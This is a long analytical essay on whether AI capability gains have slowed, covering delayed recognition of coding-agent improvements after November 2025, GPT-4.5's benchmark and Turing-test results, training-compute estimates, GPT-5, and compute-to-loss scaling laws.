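News of an improvement can also spread slowly. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model and not a scale-up of pretraining, with large gains on several difficult benchmarks. Within a year, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software, had risen from 4.4 per cent to about 72. Yet the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in TIME that many mainstream news sites still hadn't mentioned o3 weeks later (*Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, 2025). He added in his newsletter, Obsolete, that the day after the announcement, the New York Times, WIRED, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg all had headlines suggesting that progress was slowing (*Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, 2025).

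Lovely doesn't give a count of articles, and the announcement came just before Christmas, when newsrooms are short-staffed. OpenAI didn't release o3 to the public until the following April, so readers couldn't try it when it was announced, and editors may reasonably have waited for the release.

Delay is only part of Lovely's explanation for why progress had become "invisible." He also argued that most people wouldn't notice better answers to graduate-level science questions because they don't do graduate-level science. More coverage would have told these people about the gain, but they still wouldn't have seen it in their own chats.

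The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar point in Marginal Revolution's *How to think about AI progress*. He thought the best models already answered many easy questions almost perfectly, so those answers couldn't get much better. Models were still improving steadily on hard problems in mathematics and biology, but he expected these gains to take years to change daily life, partly because new drugs have to go through clinical trials. People may therefore not notice what a model's gains on hard problems have made possible until long after the model has been replaced.

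### Coding agents after November 2025

Developers left a much better record of what happened with coding agents. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a program that lets a model write code, run it, read the error messages and try again. OpenAI announced GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th. Many developers now think agents became dependable that month, though most of them didn't say so until the new year.

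The software developer Simon Willison, who later popularised the phrase "November inflection", did not notice the change at first. He tests every new model by asking it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and he thought GPT-5.1's drawings looked worse than GPT-5's. He then used Opus 4.5 on one of his own software projects during a weekend of early access. In two days it did most of the work on 20 sets of changes, which added about 2,000 lines of code and deleted about 1,200. When his access ended on Sunday evening, he finished the job with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and worked at the same pace.

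Willison (2025) wrote on release day, in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, that he couldn't say with confidence that his work had revealed a meaningful difference between the two models. He mostly blamed himself. He used to keep a collection of tasks just beyond what the best models could do, but models had solved them one by one and he hadn't found replacements. He also wished developers would publish prompts on which their previous model failed and the new one succeeded.

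In December, Willison used Codex with the newly released GPT-5.2 to translate a software library from one programming language to another. It took four and a half hours and went better than he had expected. On 4 January, he wrote that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point, where small improvements had crossed "an invisible capability line" and opened up much harder coding problems (Willison, 2026). Forty-one days earlier, he had been unable to tell Opus 4.5 from its predecessor.

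Others changed their minds around the same time. In October, Andrej Karpathy had said of agents that "they just don't work", according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes “mostly in English”* (2026). In a late January post, preserved in Karpathy (2026), *LLM Coding Notes*, he said he had gone from writing about 80 per cent of his code by hand in November to leaving about 80 per cent to agents in December. The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz called the November and December releases the tipping point, according to the trade publication LeadDev's *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026). For several later statements, which appear in Willison's *15 posts tagged “november-2025-inflection”*, the table gives the date he posted them.

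| Date | Days after Opus 4.5 | Who | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | 0 | Willison | Went back to the older model and kept the same pace |
| 4 January 2026 | 41 | Willison | The new models had crossed a line |
| 9 January | 46 | Orosz, in LeadDev | The November and December releases were the tipping point |
| 26 January | 63 | Karpathy | Agents' share of his coding rose from 20 to 80 per cent between November and December |
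| 30 January | 67 | Chris Ashworth, head of the theatre-software company QLab | Tried agents "a few weeks ago" after two years of finding AI useless |
| 18 February | 86 | Paul Ford, writer and former software executive | Claude Code "suddenly got much better" in November |
| 26 February | 94 | Karpathy | Agents basically didn't work before December and basically had since |
| 27 February | 95 | Max Woolf, a self-described sceptic | Opus 4.5 and its successors were ten times better than models only months older |

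The table gives the dates when people spoke publicly, often well after they had noticed an improvement. By their own accounts, Ford noticed in November, Karpathy in December and Ashworth probably in early January. These developers took up to about seven weeks after the release to notice, and the public statements came six to fourteen weeks after it.

Woolf suggests one reason people may notice gains before they speak about them. He complained that nobody could say publicly how much better the models had become without sounding like they were promoting AI for clicks, even though he had been trying to break the models with difficult tasks and they kept getting them right. If other developers felt the same, some may have kept quiet until more respected people had spoken. On the day Opus 4.5 came out, Anthropic had called it the best coding model in the world, but companies say such things about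 most of their models.

GitHub, a website where programmers store their code, publishes a chart of each user's activity, which provides evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The chart for Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, shows light activity from June to November 2025 and much more from December to February. He may have had other reasons to write more code that winter.

Changing how people work took longest. Karpathy wrote in January that the models' intelligence had moved well ahead of the tools, the ways of organising work and the wider spread of the technology, according to Erdscribe's summary, *Karpathy on Claude Code*. Around May, Willison wrote that developers had spent the previous six months adapting to the agents, in a passage that bubbles.town reproduces. He thought the effect on AI companies' revenue had started to appear only in April, about five months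 after the release.

#### Why a weekend wasn't long enough

In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, Willison (2026) described the November models as only "incrementally better". Yet agents went from writing code that mostly worked but needed close attention to doing what he asked almost every time. A small improvement in reliability can have this effect because an agent has to get many steps right in a row. An agent that gets each step of a 20-step task right 95 per cent of the time will finish without a mistake about 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, that rises to about 82 per cent.

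A developer who checks every step will hardly notice a change from 95 to 99 per cent. To see the difference, they have to give the agent a much larger task and let it work unsupervised, which few people do with a tool they don't yet trust. Willison's weekend test was ordinary work on an existing project, which both models could evidently do under his supervision. People may therefore have to change how they work with agents before they can find clear gains.

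A tester who already has a suitable problem can find a clear case much faster. In early March the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Anthropic had released the model three weeks earlier.

### Holidays, new tools and attention

These dates make a lag of one to three months plausible, but the new models weren't the only thing that changed that winter.

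Many developers had time off over the holidays, which may have delayed the news or brought it forward by giving people time to experiment. In an April podcast whose transcript he posted as simonw, Willison said that engineers had started tinkering with agents over the holidays, and that many people "woke up in January and February". The holidays also make it harder to know what people were reacting to. Someone who seriously tries an agent for the first time in January learns that agents work, but not that Opus 4.5 works better than the model before it. Ashworth was comparing the new tools with whatever he had tried earlier, possibly many months before.

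The tools were changing as well. *November Inflection* (2026) credits Opus 4.5 "coupled with the Claude Code harness", meaning the software around the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could summarise its earlier work when its context window filled up and then continue, which made longer tasks possible. Anthropic also charged two-thirds less for Opus 4.5 than for the previous Opus, so more people could afford to leave it running. Karpathy dates the change to December, but he may have noticed Opus 4.5 late or GPT-5.2 promptly. Willison paired Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.2 in January and with GPT-5.1 in April, so people's memory of which release made the difference is imprecise.

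Publicity may have made developers seem to agree more than they did. After a few well-known developers said that everything changed in November, others could easily give the same date for their own experience. One blogger collected several of the statements in the table under a label that already contains the conclusion, and would probably not have included a developer who tried the new models and noticed nothing.

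Nobody in the table reports a blind comparison. Only Willison describes switching back to the older model partway through a job, and he saw no difference. The later accounts could still be right, since the change in Karpathy's habits was too large for fashion alone to explain, but they can't show how much of that change came from the model.

According to sahilds1 (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes via Simon Willison*, Willison told a conference in May that it "took a little while" to become clear that November's real news was better coding agents. He attributed the improvement to a year of reinforcement learning aimed at code, which is a form of post-training, so the episode also provides little evidence about scale. It does show that an experienced tester can use a new model for two days, miss what he later considers a turning point, and need about six weeks to recognize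 it.

### GPT-4.5 in the Turing test

If GPT-4.5 had a similar delay, people should have found clear examples of its gains after the first disappointing weeks. The best candidate is a Turing test from the University of California, San Diego, which appeared about a month after the launch in Jones and Bergen (2025), *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. In each of 1,023 five-minute games, a judge chatted with a person and a model side by side and tried to tell which was the person. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the players were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from a website that pays participants in research.

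GPT-4.5's headline score of 73 per cent came from games in which Jones and Bergen told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. They didn't give GPT-4o this persona in the two main studies, so only the scores without the persona allow a fair comparison. The table lists scores with and without it separately. It includes Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released about seven months before GPT-4.5, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

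| System | Chosen as the human, no persona | Chosen as the human, with persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | does not apply |

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 scored 15 points higher than GPT-4o. The six scores in the table come from 1,023 games, an average of about 170 each. With that many games, a 15-point gap is unlikely to be luck, but the true difference could be roughly ten points smaller or larger.

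It's also doubtful how much of the gap reflects an improvement in GPT-4.5. Without a persona, Llama did as well as GPT-4.5, and ELIZA did slightly better than GPT-4o. Since ELIZA understands nothing, GPT-4o probably scored low because its manner gave it away, not because it lacked an ability that OpenAI later obtained by scaling up.

The persona results fit the lag explanation better. Llama and GPT-4.5 scored about the same under the plain instructions, but GPT-4.5 was 17 points ahead with the persona, a gap that testers who used only the plain instructions would have missed. GPT-4o has no score with the persona, and the size of GPT-4.5's lead over it depends heavily on what that score would have been. If the persona had helped GPT-4o as much as it helped Llama, GPT-4o would have scored about 39 per cent, and if it had gained as much as GPT-4.5 did, about 58. GPT-4.5 would have been well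 ahead either way, by 34 points in the first case and 15 in the second.

GPT-4 also did well in this kind of test, but the result took longer to appear. In October 2023, seven months after the model's release, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that GPT-4 had passed for human in 49.7 per cent of games with the most successful of several prompts, compared with 20 per cent for GPT-3.5. Judges talked to only one partner at a time, and real people passed 66 per cent of the time, so the scores aren't comparable with those from 2025. Still, GPT-4's lead of about 30 points over GPT-3.5 is roughly twice GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o without a persona.

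GPT-4.5's result still looks strong. When the San Diego study appeared in a scientific journal in May 2026, it included a new experiment in which 205 people had 15 minutes for each game. Dolan reports that, with a persona, GPT-5 scored 59 per cent and Llama 56 per cent. GPT-4.5 didn't take part, but Llama's score was the same as in the five-minute games, so the extra time may not have mattered much. If so, GPT-4.5 was better at passing for a person than GPT-5, the model that replaced it. However, judges in these studies relied mostly on small talk, typing mistakes and tone. GPT-4.5's strength at these is closer to the warmth reviewers noticed in its first week than to a new ability people discovered later.

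### A search that stopped early

Beyond the Turing test, few later discoveries are on record. Gwern's *‘GPT-4.5’ directory* has gained a few entries since the launch, including a 2026 benchmark in which models compete in a game of persuasion and deception. But it still has fewer than 20 links, and several are jokes or announcements.

People had little chance to find out what GPT-4.5 was good at. At first, OpenAI offered it only to developers, at a much higher price than GPT-4o, and to subscribers paying $200 a month. In April 2025, less than two months after the launch, the company said that it would switch off developers' access in July. It later removed the model from the menu on ChatGPT's website too. By August, programmers could no longer run new tests on it in the usual way, and most people who cared about difficult tasks had moved on to reasoning models. If it takes six weeks of heavy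 use to discover what a model is good at, few people used GPT-4.5 enough to do so.

The short list is therefore weaker evidence of a small gain than it would be for a cheap and popular model. But there is still some doubt about the lag explanation. By the commenter's account, clear examples from GPT-3 and GPT-4 spread almost at once, and people found some even at the hackathon that Karpathy remembers. Coding agents took longer because each test could take hours and required people to trust the agent with more work. GPT-4.5 was a chatbot, so anyone with access could compare two of its answers in a minute.

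OpenAI's staff also had the model before anyone else, and the company had a strong incentive to look for impressive examples. It had a bar exam result to show on the day GPT-4 launched, but for GPT-4.5 it showed a kinder reply to someone who had failed a test. The GPT-4.5 launch material did include at least one large and definite improvement, the SimpleQA result on obscure facts. People did not have to discover this gain themselves, yet it did little to change the argument.

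## Was the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 simply small?

Perhaps people found so few clear improvements in GPT-4.5 because there were few to find. If so, the testers who were unimpressed in February 2025 judged the model correctly. Some of the people who built it seem to have held the same opinion months before the launch.

### The reports of late 2024

In late 2024, several publications, citing unnamed employees, reported that the next large models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were falling short of expectations. OpenAI's model was called Orion and was later released as GPT-4.5. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, which summarises the reports, Orion matched GPT-4 after only a quarter of its training, but by the end it had improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

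Google employees said a larger Gemini model was bringing slower progress than they had expected. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus fell behind schedule, and staff said it wasn't performing as well as it should have for its size and cost. One explanation was a shortage of good training text, since developers had already used much of the best material on the web. OpenAI tried adding text written by other models, but employees said this made Orion too similar to those models.

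Similar reports from three companies are harder to dismiss than one failed training run. But the employees were comparing the models with their hopes, and the comparison with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was harsh, because GPT-4 had about a hundred times GPT-3's compute, while Orion had perhaps ten times GPT-4's. If that estimate is right, Orion had already used two and a half times GPT-4's compute a quarter of the way through training, and the rest of the run only multiplied that by four.

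Two former employees told Fortune that OpenAI originally intended Orion to be GPT-5, which helps to explain the disappointment. A hundredfold increase in training compute over GPT-4 would have required about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly ten times what Orion probably got.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he saw no evidence of levelling off, and Altman wrote that "there is no wall". Both were raising money for larger models at the time, so their denials are weak evidence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, thought the age of scaling was over and that scaling the right thing now mattered more.

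### What GPT-4.5 gained over GPT-4o

OpenAI's Sam Altman warned that GPT-4.5 wouldn't top the benchmarks, and the first version of the system card described it as "not a frontier model". OpenAI later removed those words, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet*. OpenAI claimed in its launch post that every tenfold increase in compute brings "novel capabilities", but it didn't name a task that GPT-4.5 could do and GPT-4o couldn't.

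OpenAI did report scores for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and the table below gives them as percentages. The fourth column shows how much less often GPT-4.5 failed than GPT-4o, because a gain of four points means more when the older model has only 18 points left to gain.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | Reduction in failures | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 38.2 | 62.5 | 39% | 15 |
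| GPQA, difficult science questions | 53.6 | 71.4 | 38% | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.3 | 36.7 | 30% | 87.3 |
| MMMLU, general knowledge in many languages | 81.5 | 85.1 | 19% | 81.1 |
| MMMU, questions with images | 69.1 | 74.4 | 17% | not given |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond, freelance programming jobs | 23.3 | 32.6 | 12% | 10.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 30.7 | 38.0 | 11% | 61.0 |

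GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all seven tests, by a lot on facts, science and mathematics and by less on programming. On the freelance jobs, which clients had paid for, GPT-4.5 completed tasks worth $186,125, compared with $138,750 for GPT-4o.

Toby Ord (2025), a philosopher at Oxford University, still thought this was a small gain for so large a model. In October 2025, in the discussion under his essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he recalled that GPT-4 had astonished people when it replaced GPT-3.5 and that evaluators had needed entirely new benchmarks to test what it could do. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 seemed to him to involve "climbing about half of one benchmark". He accepted that the evidence was subjective and disputable, but he didn't think the burden of proof lay mainly with people who saw a smaller jump.

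By Karpathy's rule of thumb, the steps from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 were each about a tenfold increase in training compute. Ord remembers people being astonished by the first, so calling GPT-4.5 only half a generation beyond GPT-4 does not answer him.

Ord's "half of one benchmark" is an understatement, though. He doesn't say which benchmark he means, but the seven gains in the table add up to 95 points, nearly the full range of a benchmark scored from 0 to 100. This sum is crude because it depends on which tests OpenAI chose to include. It also measures the gain from GPT-4o, and the gain from GPT-4, which Ord was discussing, should be larger.

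#### Why better recall hardly shows in a chat

The gain on SimpleQA is large, yet OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 for everyday requests only 57 per cent of the time. Both results can be right, because everyday requests seldom depend on obscure facts. A well-known fact appears thousands of times in a model's training text, and an obscure one perhaps a handful of times. Larger models can generally learn a fact from fewer mentions, so their extra knowledge is mostly of things people rarely ask about.

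Suppose one request in 20 depends on a fact as obscure as those in SimpleQA. GPT-4.5 would do better on about 24 per cent of those requests, or 1.2 per cent of all requests. If judges split evenly on the rest, its win rate would rise from 50 to 50.6 per cent. Someone who asked only about obscure facts and knew the answers would prefer GPT-4.5 about 62 per cent of the time.

Most people who ask such questions don't know the answers, however, and both models gave them little sign of which answers were made up. GPT-4o's rates of correct and made-up answers on SimpleQA add up to 100 per cent, and GPT-4.5's to 99.6 per cent, so the two models almost never declined to answer. Nearly all of the gain came from confident errors becoming correct answers.

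#### How reasoning models hid the rest

The gains in science and mathematics should have been easier to see. GPT-4o averaged about three correct answers out of 30 on the two papers of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, and GPT-4.5 averaged 11. But o3-mini averaged about 26, so people with hard mathematics problems had already switched to a different kind of model.

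These reasoning models had improved without being scaled up. Ord estimates that the extra training for the first of them added only about 1 per cent to the cost of pretraining. This training taught the models to use much longer chains of thought well, about 30 times as long in one of his examples, and most of the improvement came from the extra length. A developer could therefore gain far more in mathematics from reasoning than from ten times as much pretraining.

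Price made the comparison worse for GPT-4.5. Willison reports that at launch developers paid $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5 and $15 for o1, OpenAI's larger reasoning model. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow writes that o3-mini was about 50 times cheaper than GPT-4.5, and complains that OpenAI's launch video drew attention to the small improvements over GPT-4o instead of GPT-4.5's strengths.

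The field had also begun to move faster. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, while the best score for a model without reasoning has risen by only 6. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, but people judged it against the progress of models that were.

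Reasoning can't explain all of the disappointment. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". Claude 3.6 Sonnet was a smaller model, and it didn't use reasoning either. This is an outsider's belief about what OpenAI thought, but if he is right, Anthropic used better methods to get more coding ability from less pretraining.

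### Which GPT-4?

All seven gains in OpenAI's table are measured against GPT-4o, which may already have included part of the improvement from the original GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. One participant in the discussion after the launch suggested thinking of GPT-4o as "GPT-4.25". He estimated that some of the newer models had used four to five times GPT-4's compute, and that GPT-4.5 had used only three to four times more than those models.

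Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, estimates such numbers by taking the largest group of chips a developer could plausibly have used each year and multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each. Another reader cited his figures to Ord.

| Year of training | Chips he assumes | Peak speed (FLOP per second) | Multiple of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 24,000 A100s | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
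| 2023 (some later models) | 30,000 H100s | 3 × 10¹⁹ | about 4 |
| 2024 (GPT-4.5) | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | about 14 |

GPT-4.5 used only a little over three times the compute of the 2023 models, if each training run took equally long and used the chips equally well. Nesov concludes from GPT-4.5 that "increasing compute by 3x is not very impressive", and that nobody should judge much larger increases by this one.

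These are guesses about hardware, and they conflict with some other estimates of the models' compute. If newer models used four to five times GPT-4's compute and GPT-4.5 used three to four times more than that, GPT-4.5 used 12 to 20 times GPT-4's compute. Karpathy's figure is ten times, which would be only 2 to 2.5 times as much as those newer models used. Epoch AI thinks that most leading models of the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. In that case, if Karpathy's figure is right, GPT-4.5 would have used more than three times as much as most of its rivals, and possibly close to ten times as much as some of them.

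GPT-4o is an awkward case for the theory. tmychow reports estimates, which Epoch AI derived from price and speed, that models such as GPT-4o were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4. Training compute is roughly

6 × active parameters × training tokens,

where the active parameters are the internal numbers a model uses for each token. If GPT-4o had a quarter of GPT-4's active parameters but used four times its compute, it must have trained on 16 times as many tokens. GPT-4 reportedly trained on 13 trillion, so GPT-4o would have needed more than 200 trillion. That is hard to believe when employees were complaining of a shortage of good text. Either GPT-4o was larger than its price and speed suggested, or it was a small model that owed its quality to better data and better post-training.

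The gains in the table are respectable if GPT-4.5 used two or three times as much compute as GPT-4, but they look much less impressive if it used ten times as much.

#### One large step cut into several

Users had already seen intermediate improvements before GPT-4.5, even if extra compute didn't produce them. After GPT-4, OpenAI released updates to it, then GPT-4 Turbo, several versions of GPT-4o and its first reasoning models. tmychow considers these releases the biggest reason for the disappointment with GPT-4.5. Users had not seen comparable improvements before GPT-4. At its launch, OpenAI showed it turning a hand-drawn sketch of a website into a working one, which seemed unimaginable for GPT-3.5.

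If OpenAI had reached GPT-4's 70 per cent win rate over GPT-3.5 through four releases with equal gains, people would have preferred each new model to the one before it only about 55 per cent of the time. Each release would probably have seemed like a small improvement, and by the fourth, few people would have been comparing it with the first.

One reader in the same online discussion disagreed. They had stopped following the updates as these became more frequent, so they felt they should still have noticed a large jump from the original GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and they hadn't. This is a fair objection, but the reader was comparing a new model with a memory of one from two years earlier. To test the impression, they would have had to give both models the same prompts.

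When GPT-4.5 came out, developers could still use the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so people could have compared the two directly. A few enthusiasts preferred that version to everything OpenAI had released since. They had complained that GPT-4 Turbo, which was faster and cheaper, scored higher on benchmarks but had lost some of the original's depth, which they called "big model smell". People used the same phrase for what GPT-4.5 had and GPT-4o lacked. If the enthusiasts were right, GPT-4o was worse than the original GPT-4 in the same ways that GPT-4.5 seemed better, and comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o would exaggerate what the scale-up had added. GPT-4o was probably better than the original GPT-4 at factual questions and mathematics, but the original may have had the better style.

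Direct comparisons with the March 2023 model are scarce. OpenAI's launch table doesn't include it. Karpathy's five polls may have used it, and GPT-4.5 lost four of them. In the thread under Ord's essay, a commenter named Peter claimed, without giving a source, that GPT-4.5 scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench. That would put GPT-4 at about 4 per cent, which is believable, since the top score was only 4.4 per cent before it began its rapid climb. But programmers had also written much better software for letting a model search through files and test its changes, so part of such an increase may have come from the software rather than the model.

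### How much came from pretraining?

Ord doubted that comparing GPT-4.5 with the original GPT-4 would make a better case for it. He agreed that GPT-4 had improved after its release, but he attributed this to post-training and asked whether OpenAI had given GPT-4.5 the same post-training. If it had, he argued, ten times the compute had added little beyond that. If it hadn't, he wondered why the company would put so little work into its most expensive model unless it already thought the model wasn't very good.

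OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) largely answers the question about ordinary post-training. It says that GPT-4.5 builds on GPT-4o and scales pretraining further, using some new post-training techniques alongside traditional ones similar to GPT-4o's. Both models had a training cut-off of October 2023, so more recent text can't explain any advantage GPT-4.5 had in knowledge. This makes them a better pair for seeing the effect of pretraining than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The gains in OpenAI's table are therefore a reasonable estimate of what the larger pretraining run added, although the new techniques may account for some of them. Whether the gains count as "little", as Ord says, depends on how much compute increased, which nobody outside OpenAI knows.

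tmychow tried to work out what the step should have added. In 2024, Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, over about eight months. Because they came out so close together, tmychow assumes that Meta's methods hardly changed and that differences in compute explain most of the differences in score. The article fits a curve to the eight models' compute and benchmark results, then extends it to ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5's actual results were on the curve or above it. A second calculation, which allowed for more efficient training methods since GPT-4, gave similar results.

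On this evidence, GPT-4.5 gained about as much as a model of its size should have, and people had simply hoped for more. But the largest Llama model used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the formula above, so tmychow had to extend the curve about fivefold beyond the last data point. Also, all eight models had gone through post-training, as had GPT-4.5. A reader of the article pointed out that post-training has become more effective over time and possibly more focused on the benchmarks, and that nobody can separate its effect without access to the models from before post-training. If OpenAI's post-training was better than Meta's, GPT-4.5 could have landed on the curve even if its pretraining had fallen short.

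#### Why OpenAI didn't turn it into a reasoning model

OpenAI didn't give GPT-4.5 the newer kind of post-training that had produced o1 and o3-mini. Ord asks why the company didn't make a reasoning version. If the reason is that it would have been too slow or too expensive, he considers this a serious flaw in making models larger.

Nesov thinks the hardware wasn't ready. He guesses that GPT-4.5 had around 7 trillion parameters, which would need about 7 terabytes of memory at one byte each. Until shortly before he wrote, the best servers not using Google's own chips had 1.5 terabytes of fast memory, so OpenAI would have had to split the model across several of them. This slows down the generation of each token, and reasoning models generate a lot of tokens. Newer racks with 13.7 terabytes were only just coming into use in large numbers.

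Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI used a smaller model for reasoning training because it was the faster way to get a better product. Reasoning training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and it needs good practice tasks, which take time to design. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic, whose models had been doing better at coding.

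OpenAI had described GPT-4.5 as a stronger foundation for future reasoning models. If that was true, some of the gain from scaling up would have appeared only after reasoning training. OpenAI never released a reasoning model under the GPT-4.5 name, so users could not find out.

Ord also treats OpenAI's actions as a judgment on the model, since the company made little of the launch and withdrew GPT-4.5 soon afterwards. This shows that the model wasn't worth its price to OpenAI, but even a substantial gain may not be worth thirty times the price. In its launch post, OpenAI had already said that GPT-4.5 was too expensive to replace GPT-4o and that the company hadn't decided whether to keep offering the model to developers. Peter, replying to Ord, argued that reasoning training offered more improvement per dollar at the time, so a sensible company would have spent its money on that even if pretraining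 was still working as well as ever.

### Why GPT-5 is poor evidence about scale

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, many people took it as proof that scaling had stalled. Its whole-number name had led people to expect another step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) counted GPT-4.5 among the incremental releases that had come out instead of GPT-5, and called the change from giant leaps to incremental gains a defining feature of the industry.

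But GPT-5 probably wasn't a scale-up. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. With the new methods, tripling the compute for post-training helped at least as much as tripling it for pretraining, and it added very little to the total because post-training was such a small part of it. On Epoch's account, OpenAI therefore took a smaller model than GPT-4.5 and did as much post-training on it as its time, data and experiments allowed. Meanwhile, OpenAI's total spending on research compute was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

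If Epoch AI is right that GPT-5 was trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, people's disappointment with GPT-5 is weak evidence about what more compute would have done.

Critics reasonably reply by asking why GPT-5 wasn't a much larger model. One of them argued that OpenAI had tried for two years, at enormous cost, to build a model much bigger and more capable than GPT-4, and had failed. In this view, OpenAI settled for GPT-5 because further scaling wasn't worthwhile.

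Transformer's more mundane explanation is that OpenAI didn't have enough chips. OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s for around three months to train GPT-4. An H100 is about three times as fast, so a run a hundred times larger would take roughly 800,000 H100s for the same length of time. OpenAI had about 500,000 chips of all kinds at the start of 2025, by You's estimate, and it needed many of those to answer users' requests and run experiments. It therefore couldn't have trained a successor to GPT-4 with a hundred times the compute that year, whatever it thought of the returns. But the shortage doesn't explain why OpenAI chose to make GPT-5 smaller than GPT-4.5, since it had already managed a run of GPT-4.5's size. The critics are partly right about that choice, because OpenAI had found a better use for its compute.

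#### A large step or a small one?

GPT-5 also shows how much the choice of baseline affects what people see. Epoch AI compared its benchmark gains over GPT-4 with GPT-4's gains over GPT-3, and found dramatic improvements both times. Its analysts used the tests that people were paying attention to in each period, a method they call naive. By the time of GPT-5, models had more or less mastered the tests that had shown GPT-4's progress, so the second comparison needed different ones. That makes it impossible to tell which step was larger. People also tend to pay attention to tests that the newest models are just learning to pass, so almost any generation would look impressive by this method.

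Still, GPT-5 meets the standard that Ord set for GPT-4.5, because it improved on GPT-4 so much that evaluators needed new benchmarks to measure the gain.

Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, compared the model with that summer's rivals and saw hardly any leap. GPT-5 scored in about the same range on GPQA as the best models from Google and xAI, and it did not beat Grok 4 on two sets of abstract puzzles, ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2. Its score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, improved on earlier results but was in line with the existing trend. Its lead on a test of online research was within the margin of error.

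Wildeford and Epoch AI don't contradict each other. Someone who had last used a chatbot in 2023 would have found GPT-5 enormously better, while someone who had used o3 the week before would have noticed much less. Most people who write launch-day reviews are in the second group. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* adds that expectations had changed. GPT-3.5 had been useful for little beyond showing that a chatbot could work, but companies such as Duolingo and Morgan Stanley began building GPT-4 into their products, so every later model had to improve on something people already found useful.

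A fault on launch day added to the bad impression. GPT-5 was a group of models with a router, a program that sent each request either to a quick model or to one that reasons first. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that the router failed, so some users who thought they were seeing the best OpenAI could do may have been getting answers from the weaker model.

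## Does each tenfold increase in compute buy less noticeable behaviour?

Even if GPT-4.5's gain was small, OpenAI may have done nothing wrong. The third explanation is that each tenfold increase in compute changes a model's behaviour less than the one before. On a graph of noticeable behaviour against compute, with every tenfold increase taking up the same width, the curve would rise steeply until about GPT-4 and then flatten. A tenfold increase would now make about as much noticeable difference as a doubling once did.

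Taken literally, this claim means that a tenfold increase in compute now achieves only what a doubling used to. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so matching the effect of an old tenfold increase would now take about 2,000 times as much compute. Starting from GPT-4, that comes to about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 40 times the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra.

The shape of the curve depends on how loss falls as compute grows and on how behaviour changes as loss falls. These two relationships can bend in opposite directions.

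### From compute to loss

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls as a power of compute:

loss = k × compute^−0.05

Doubling the compute lowers loss by 3.4 per cent, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes 20 doublings, or about a million times as much compute. OpenAI later reported a similar drop in loss for predicting its own code, about 8 per cent from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which used roughly ten times as much compute.

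In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord argues that people were wrong to find this result so impressive. Both axes of the original graphs are logarithmic, which makes the trends look like straight lines and hides how slowly loss falls. He suggests treating the reciprocal of loss as a measure of accuracy, so that halving the loss doubles the accuracy. By this measure, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely see powers above three in problems they consider tractable.

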